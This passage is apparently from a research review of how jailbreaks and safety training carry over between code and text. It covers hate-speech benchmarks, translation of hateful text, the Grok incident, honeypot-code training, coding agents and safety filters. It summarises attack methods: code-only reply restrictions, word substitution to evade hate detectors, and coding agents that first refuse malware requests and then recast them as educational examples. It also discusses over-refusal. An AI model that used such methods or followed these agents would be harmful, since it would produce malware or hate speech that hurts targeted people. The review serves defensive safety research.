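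There is less evidence on election deception. Liu and colleagues' other set of 96 harmful requests included 12 on election manipulation, alongside subjects such as military coups and press censorship, but their main results combine the categories. Twelve requests would also be too few to estimate a rate precisely. Mass persuasion is even harder to test with individual requests, because a campaign of thousands of tailored messages supporting a candidate may be harmful even though each message would normally be acceptable on its own.

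## Restrictions on hateful and other sensitive content

A single hateful message can be enough to do harm, whereas a persuasion campaign may need thousands of messages. Chat models seem harder to jailbreak for hateful content than for most other subjects. In the 2023 tests on GPT-4, jailbreaks overcame a smaller share of refusals on hateful, harassing or violent content than on any other restricted topic. When researchers attacked GPT models through code completion, the models resisted producing hate speech better than any other category. Hate speech would therefore be a fairly hard test of whether an attack used in malware tests transfers.

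### What counts as hateful

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested hate-speech detectors, programs that label text as hateful or not. They used the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity.

Companies define hateful content slightly differently. OpenAI's detector targets content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on eight grounds, including caste and disability. Google's targets negative or hateful comments about someone's identity, and Meta's targets abusive speech aimed at group characteristics. Shen and colleagues treat these definitions as compatible with the UN's, but a mildly negative generalization about a nationality could meet Google's definition without meeting OpenAI's.

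Whether words are abusive can also depend on the setting. A historian may quote a propaganda poster, and a novelist may write dialogue for a bigoted character. A moderator may ask a model whether a post breaks the rules, or ask for a translation so she can decide. A model that refused hateful words wherever they occurred could not help any of these people with that work.

Detectors often flag text that isn't hateful. Shen and colleagues replaced words one at a time in 1,000 samples to see which most affected three detectors' verdicts. The most influential word for all three was "gay", which most people use as an ordinary description. Swearing also misled the detectors. Among samples that human readers judged not hateful, 53% of GPT-4's contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Google's detector, Perspective, correctly cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful samples but only 46.3%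 of GPT-4's.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and found a more extreme case. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. One sentence that detectors wrongly flagged was by a writer who was glad to be gay. Their own collection has only 486 samples for each group, so the counts probably include the human-written comments they also tested. Becker and colleagues suspect that the problem came from their choice of thresholds, the scores above which a detector calls a text hateful, because it did not appear in the original results.

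### Requests for hateful text

HateBench also measures how often models write hate speech. Shen and colleagues used six short requests about each of 34 identity groups, three negative and three neutral or positive. They sent each request on its own and inside each of two existing jailbreak prompts, and sent every version three times to each of six models. At least two people labelled each of the 11,016 answers as hateful, not hateful or a refusal.

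About 9% of answers to plain requests were hateful, compared with 45% of answers to jailbroken ones. Overcoming refusals doesn't explain the whole increase. GPT-3.5 gave 1,079 hateful answers, but only 918 of the 1,836 requests it received were negative, so at least 161 of the hateful answers were to neutral or positive requests. The jailbreaks seem to have made the model more abusive in general, as well as less likely to refuse.

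Becker and colleagues sent the same number of requests to the same six models and three newer ones.

| Model | Hateful answers, first study | Hateful answers, repeat | Refusals, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 7B | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
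| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

They conclude that developers of newer models have added safeguards. This is probably true of OpenAI's models, but the zeros are weaker evidence about hate speech than they seem. A model that refused every plain negative request and everything inside a jailbreak prompt would refuse 1,530 times. GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b each came within ten refusals of that number. They had probably learned to recognize the two jailbreaks, which were already public, and refused whatever was inside them, including requests for compliments. The result doesn't show how they would respond to a request for hate speech inside an unfamiliar jailbreak.

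The rise on the older open models is also doubtful. Becker and colleagues used the same versions of Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT as the first study, yet OPT's hateful answers more than doubled, probably in part because GPT-5-mini, rather than people, labelled the answers. It agreed with a human reader on 87.6% of 900 answers, but disagreed on 36% of OPT's, mostly by calling non-hateful text hateful. It made no errors on the 200 answers from GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, so the zeros reported for those two models are more reliable.

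### Hateful text that the user supplies

A user can also supply hateful text and ask for something harmless, such as a translation. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this using 1,357 harmful texts written by an uncensored model. They combined each text with nine harmless tasks, tested nine models, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to judge the answers.

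The table gives the average number of tasks, out of nine, in which a text led to a harmful answer. The categories come from the same moderation tool, which separates hate from harassment. A threatening letter to a neighbour would normally count as harassment, and as hate only if it attacked him for his identity.

| Content supplied | All nine models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.88 |
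| Harassment | 1.76 | 3.08 | 3.96 |
| Self-harm | 2.02 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Sexual content | 3.52 | 2.84 | 5.09 |
| Graphic violence | 4.81 | 6.42 | 7.19 |

Hate had the lowest average of all ten categories in the study. Newer models were not always stricter. Across all categories, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in 3.2 tasks per text, compared with 1.9 for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

Whether these answers are failures is debatable. Chu and colleagues compare models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse work that could harm the public. But a moderator or a court may need an accurate translation of a hateful post, and the moderation tool would probably mark that translation as harmful because the original was. In the tests, the models were not told who wanted the text or why, so a developer could reasonably decide to allow translation by default.

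Models gave harmful answers much more often when reproducing harmful material than when creating it. Over all categories, they did so in 51% of translations and 40% of summaries. The rate was 7% when they had to write new posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group.

CodeJailbreaker, the malware attack, puts the harmful purpose in background material, where models may not check for it. Chu and colleagues' results suggest that models also miss or tolerate harm outside the instruction when the output is ordinary text, which makes transfer more plausible. However, CodeJailbreaker gets a model to write a program that the user doesn't yet have. The closest task in their study is writing new posts, where models rarely gave harmful answers.

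In a further test, Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts and told them to check first whether the content was safe. The results were judged by hand. The share of harmful answers fell below 5% on five of the models, and from 100% to 28% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models could evidently detect the hate but didn't always act on it, which resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can detect harm without refusing. The test included only hateful texts, so it doesn't show how many harmless translations the safety check would block.

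Chu and colleagues also read 500 examples from a large public set of safety-training data and found none that resembled a translation task. This is consistent with mismatched generalization, although commercial developers may train on different data.

Llama Guard 2, one of Meta's safety filters, stopped every harmful translation when the hateful text appeared alone. But when the text appeared among ordinary news articles, GPT-5.2 still produced a harmful translation for 90 of the 94 texts. Checking the input in smaller pieces reduced this to 16. OpenAI's moderation tool let through only five, or one when it checked smaller pieces. The low average for hate in the table therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 refuses to translate hateful text.

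### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate, which makes the episode sound like a jailbreak.

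xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said it had updated code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted posts on X, and it stayed live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

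A jailbreak gets past restrictions that the operator wants to keep. In Grok's case, xAI had weakened the restrictions itself, for everyone. The two can overlap, because Grok copied some of the extremism from users' posts, and some users may have tried to provoke it. But if xAI's account is correct, the same posts from the same users would probably have received milder answers from the same model two days earlier.

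xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of what set off the posts, but a model with a stronger trained refusal might have ignored the instructions. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact, which Poynter owns, that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change how it responds. xAI's first response was to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), which suggests a filter on the output rather than a change to the model.

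Anyone who tested an attack on Grok during those 16 hours could have recorded an unusually high success rate that had little to do with the attack. Tests of commercial chatbots therefore need a baseline from the same day, since operators can change a chatbot's instructions without telling users.

### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers publish their own safety results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The failure rate fell by more than half, but older tests like this one leave little room for improvement.

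OpenAI now uses harder tests built from conversations that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. The lower refusal rate matters because a model can improve its safety score by refusing more. On hateful requests that combined text with an image, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant.

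Astra also improved on conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the user's intention. A safe answer in these conversations has to calm the situation, so refusal alone isn't a good measure of safety. For users under 18, Astra applied the limits on sexual content and self-harm more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model against jailbreaks, but its fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biological risks, violence and cybersecurity and does not include hate speech. Whether the improvement extends to hate speech is a question of transfer.

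Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. It responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs, but the two models had similar results on child safety and mental health. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

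### When a hateful answer counts as a success

A hateful sentence can do harm as soon as someone reads it, while a malicious program must also work. The share of requests that a model doesn't refuse should therefore be closer to the share that produce something harmful for hate speech than for code. The two shares can still differ because, as Mu points out, an answer can contain toxic language without doing what the request asked, and a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. A judge that looks for toxic words would overrate attacks that make a model swear and underrate attacks that produce politely worded prejudice.

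Someone who wants to spread hate online must also get it past a platform's detectors, which is the nearest equivalent to making a program run. Shen and colleagues took 120 model-written messages that three detectors had flagged and altered them automatically to try to get them past a detector. The most effective method, which replaced words with others of similar meaning, succeeded on about 97% of the messages, but it needed between 207 and 329 queries per message on average, which a platform might notice.

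Becker and colleagues found that these rates were somewhat too high. OpenAI's detector had scored six of the 120 messages below the threshold before anyone altered them. On a new random sample, success rates for the attacks they could compare averaged about six points lower. Evading a detector also doesn't guarantee that a message remains hateful. When a language model rewrote messages to evade Perspective, Becker and colleagues read ten of the rewrites and found that four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group.

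Hate speech takes little skill to write, so the best attacks on malware requests may not be the best ones to try on hate speech. In the SpecCloak study, for example, GPT-5.6-terra refused few AdvPrompter requests but produced no working malware in response. A researcher who chose attacks by whether they produced working malware would discard AdvPrompter, even though it might do better on hate speech if the model's answers were coherent and on topic.

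Models' extra safeguards against hateful content also complicate a test that pairs code requests with text requests. If an attack got a model to write a program that posts hateful messages, but not to write a hateful message itself, the cause could be either those safeguards or the change from code to text. Including pairs on less guarded subjects, such as fraud, would help separate the two.

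## Whether protection carries over between code and text

Training a model to refuse malware requests might also make it better at refusing requests for threatening letters. If refusal is shared between code and text, protection should carry over from code to text just as an attack would, but if mismatched generalization is right, protection should extend little beyond the kinds of request and reply in the training data.

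*Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that refusing to write a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) and refusing to explain how keyloggers work plausibly depend on different mechanisms. If so, a developer would have to train both kinds of refusal. The main training experiments don't test this, because they use code requests for both training and testing. They do show whether protection survives smaller changes, such as a new form of reply or a new set of malware requests.

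### Refusing in words and in code

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to resist CodeSpear, their attack that restricts replies to code. A model that has learned to refuse only in natural language has no safe reply under this restriction, so the researchers taught models to reply with harmless code unrelated to the request, which they call honeypot code.

They used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. For a request p and a reply y, the score is

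s(p, y) = β log [P(y | p) / P₀(y | p)]

where P is the probability of the reply under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. With y⁺ as the better reply and y⁻ as the worse one, training minimizes the average of

L = −log σ(s(p, y⁺) − s(p, y⁻))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both scores are zero, so L is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the difference is log 4 and L falls to about 0.22.

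Some pairs ranked a written refusal above honeypot code, and others ranked honeypot code above harmful code. A comparison version of each model used the same 2,000 malicious code requests, but all of its pairs ranked a written refusal above harmful code.

An invented example shows why the honeypot pairs matter. Suppose the comparison training leaves a model with a 95% chance of refusing in words, a 4% chance of writing harmful code and a 1% chance of writing harmless code. If the user's setting rules out words, the other two chances scale up to 80% and 20%. The model refuses reliably in conversation and still writes malware four times out of five. Honeypot pairs change the balance between the two kinds of code. (The real setting works one token at a time, so the arithmetic is only approximate.)

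The table gives the attack success rate averaged over RMCBench and MalwareBench.

| Model | Replies allowed | Original | Trained on written refusals | Trained with honeypot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Any | 28.36% | 5.41% | 2.08% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code only | 83.11% | 77.39% | 5.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Any | 71.88% | 34.33% | 22.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code only | 84.28% | 45.53% | 5.61% |
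| Llama 3 8B | Any | 54.46% | 9.52% | 4.82% |
| Llama 3 8B | Code only | 66.74% | 46.64% | 7.87% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, training on written refusals almost eliminated harmful output in normal use, but the reduction was only about a quarter as large when the model could reply only in code. Protection carried over better on the other two models. The same training lowered harmful output on Qwen2.5-7B by 38 points in normal use and 39 points when only code was possible, and on Llama 3 8B by 45 and 20 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard safety training fails once a model can't refuse in words, which is too strong for these two models.

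Mismatched generalization predicts the coding model's result, but the result doesn't rule out a shared refusal mechanism. The model may have detected the harm and activated that mechanism, but the setting removed the only way it had learned to refuse. Measuring the refusal direction while the model writes the malware would help distinguish these explanations.

Honeypot code has to be varied, because an attacker can rule out a single type of harmless program. When the researchers tightened the setting to exclude the do-nothing programs that GPT-5 often wrote, the success rate on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70%. An attacking model that could adjust the setting up to ten times per request succeeded at most 12.64% of the time against the models trained with honeypot code. That test counted only the last answer, so an attacker who kept the best answer might have done better.

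### The cost to ordinary coding

Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of harmless programming exercises each model solved on its first attempt. After honeypot training, the average over two sets of exercises fell from 68.6% to 66.9% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% on Llama 3 8B. They call these declines acceptable, though Llama's 6.8-point drop seems large. On Qwen2.5-7B the average rose from 49.3% to 51.5%, probably because the training included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks. Those tasks may also have offset part of the decline that the safety training caused in the other two models.

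Training on written refusals alone lowered exercise scores more on all three models, so teaching a safe reply in code does not seem to add to the loss. But the exercises are short and look nothing like malware, so they can't show how a trained model would treat a legitimate request for a program that monitors a network. A model that misjudged such a request in the code-only setting would return unrelated code with no explanation.

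### From one set of malware requests to another

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested whether training models on one collection of malicious coding requests helps protect them against others. The collection covers 13 categories of malware and includes plain requests, single-message jailbreaks and conversations that spread a malicious task over several harmless-looking messages. They trained nine open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on about 10,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary coding tasks.

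The table shows refusal rates averaged over the nine models. The researchers kept the training data free of logic bombs, which are malware triggered by a date or an event.

| Test requests | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCHA, mixed categories | 27.5% | 55.2% | +27.7 |
| MoCHA, logic bombs | 17.1% | 40.0% | +22.9 |
| RMCBench | 29.8% | 51.6% | +21.8 |
| MaliciousGPT | 58.5% | 83.7% | +25.2 |
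| HarmBench, code requests only | 78.3% | 90.9% | +12.6 |
| AdvBench, code requests only | 98.4% | 100% | +1.6 |

(The abstract claims gains of up to 32.4% on outside test sets. That figure matches the total gain on MaliciousGPT for all nine models divided by seven.)

Protection carried over well to a new category of malware and to two test sets that other researchers had built. The last two rows, HarmBench and AdvBench, are less informative. The HarmBench percentages imply that it used only 22 requests, so the average gain was fewer than three requests per model. AdvBench left almost no room for improvement.

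Zhou and colleagues could have tested transfer from code to text with fairly little extra work. They had models trained only on malicious coding examples, and they could have tried those models on the many natural-language requests in the rest of AdvBench and HarmBench. They would have needed to combine the requests with attacks, since models already refuse most of them without an attack.

After the training, eight of the nine models scored 0.5 to 3.9 points lower on ordinary coding exercises, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.3 points higher. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, these exercises don't measure whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble malware. Some of the added protection could therefore come from excessive refusal of the kind Xue and colleagues produced.

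### From chat to coding agents

A coding agent connects a language model to tools that let it plan a task, edit files and run programs over many steps. Developers usually safety-train the model before anyone builds an agent around it. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests inside an agent by sending openly malicious code requests to seven models, first directly and then through an agent called OpenHands.

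| Model | Success without agent | Success with agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.75% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.00% | 72.50% |

Six of the seven models produced harmful code more often inside the agent. The reported average increase of 1.6 times is the mean of the seven models' individual ratios. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or 1.4 times. GPT-4.1 is a doubtful exception, because it agreed to help in about 35% of cases but often stopped to ask a question that nobody was there to answer.

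In the agents' logs, the model often refused at first, but the agent software automatically told it to continue. While planning its next step, the model then reinterpreted the task as an educational example and gradually expanded it into a full program. Refusals may have been lost because the agent gave the model several chances to comply, while the direct test gave it only one. A person who kept asking in an ordinary chat might have a similar effect, and the comparison can't separate the effect of persistence from that of the tools or the coding setting.

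Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) also studied refusals that weaken after they begin, in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They found that code models fine-tuned on harmful data can initially favour refusal without sustaining it through the rest of the answer, even though their activations still contain clear information about which requests are harmful. Their defence, SAFEHOLD, preserves the original model's probabilities at the first position of the answer and trains the model on the complete refusal. They report that it limits the damage from harmful fine-tuning while preserving performance on harmless tasks.

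Saha and colleagues also varied how much malicious code the agent found in its working folder. Across six models, the average attack success rate was 58% in an empty folder, 71% when the agent had to complete a single malicious file, and 74% when it had to complete a project of several files. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 32% to 88% and then 91%. The surrounding code may have weakened refusal, but the tasks also differed, because an agent that fills a gap in existing malware writes less of it than one that starts from nothing.

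The judge may also have given agents credit for malware that was already there. In the single-file test, the agent failed to edit the file properly in about 11% of runs. Only 4% of runs produced a program that ran without errors, compared with 27% in the empty folder and 31% in the larger projects.

As a simple defence, the researchers added an instruction telling the agent to inspect both the request and the folder for harm before starting work. On the multi-file projects, this lowered compliance by 19 to 43 points on four of five models and had almost no effect on Qwen3-235B. Every project in the test was malicious, so it is unclear how often the instruction would make an agent refuse legitimate security work.

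### Restating a request before checking it

A filter can apply the same standard to code and text only if it detects harm in both. Chen and colleagues designed a filter, SpecReveal, for attacks written as engineering specifications. One language model restates the request in plain language, and another checks both the original and the restatement. The filter blocks the request if either looks harmful.

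They tested it on 100 SpecCloak prompts and 100 harmless programming requests on related subjects, with o4-mini as the judge. WildGuard, a general safety classifier, used its own model instead of o4-mini.

| Check | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original or restatement looks harmful | 98 | 21 |
| Both look harmful | 80 | 9 |
| Restatement only | 88 | 18 |
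| Original only | 90 | 12 |
| Original, marked as material to examine | 94 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 27 | 25 |

(The abstract gives a detection rate of 96.88%, which would fit 155 of the full set of 160 attack prompts.)

Most of the protection came from the judge. With o4-mini as the judge, checking the original request alone caught 90 attacks. Adding the restatement caught eight more but also blocked nine more harmless requests. Restating helped much more with Llama 3 8B as the judge, raising the number of attacks caught from 15 to 40 without blocking any harmless requests. This suggests that weaker models have trouble detecting harm in a specification, while o4-mini can usually detect it in the original request.

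However, o4-mini had refused only 46 of the 160 SpecCloak prompts when it received them as programming tasks, so it detected much more harm when judging than it acted on when programming. As with the hateful translations in Chu and colleagues' study, some of the missing protection may therefore come from the model failing to check for harm it can recognize.

WildGuard flagged nearly as many harmless requests as attacks, so it could hardly tell them apart. Mismatched generalization would predict this for a classifier trained on few specifications. But Chen and colleagues give no WildGuard results for the same malicious requests in plain language, so the specification format may not be the cause. Safety classifiers can also fail by producing a substantive answer instead of a safety verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025)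 reports that two classifiers did this in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

A 21% false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a real product. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 requests the filter would catch 98 of the 100 malicious ones and block about 21,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 215 would be malicious. The false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same categories as the malware. Most of the harmless requests it blocked were in two categories dominated by tasks such as network administration. The specification format was not the cause, since in a separate test the filter blocked 17% of harmless specifications and 19% of harmless requests in ordinary language.

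### Stronger filters for some topics

Developers have put much of their filtering effort into a few dangerous subjects, above all biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic's researchers, describes a recent design in which one classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a disguised answer may look harmless by itself. To save compute, a lighter check runs first and sends only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. The system also uses probes that read the model's activations. The paper quotes a description of the first tier of OpenAI's own system, a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology.

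This investment has a large effect. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker compared how long it took to jailbreak one model on different subjects. A narrow set of biological misuse requests took about five hours, while other harmful categories took about ten minutes. The speaker attributed the gap to companies' dedicated work on preventing a subset of misuse, and noted that a model can look very robust in its system card even though users quickly get toxic output from it.

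The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also found a large improvement in protection against biological misuse. The Institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, on two leading systems released six months apart, and the later system took them about 40 times as much effort. Protection varied greatly with the provider, the type of request and whether anyone can download the model's weights. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards.

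These comparisons support the topic view, since the same model can take about 30 times longer to jailbreak on one subject than on others. They don't give separate times for hate speech or politics, and the systems are from 2025 or earlier. Times within the other categories could also differ widely, even though they are reported together as "ten minutes".

Hateful content does not seem to receive comparable protection. OpenAI's moderation tool stopped almost all the hateful translations in Chu and colleagues' test, so poor detection is probably not the reason. Providers may be reluctant to filter hateful text by default because it has so many legitimate uses. A filter for political requests would be even harder to justify in a democracy.

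Restricted access is another way to protect dangerous capabilities. For example, a provider could let only vetted security firms use a model's most advanced hacking abilities, while the public version refuses those requests. This depends on identifying legitimate users. A security firm can show that it has permission to test a client's systems, but there is no obvious credential to require from someone requesting a political essay.

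Topic-specific filters can also distort tests of transfer on commercial products. If a product filters cyber requests but not hateful ones, the same attack could fail on code and succeed on text even if the model itself refused both equally often.
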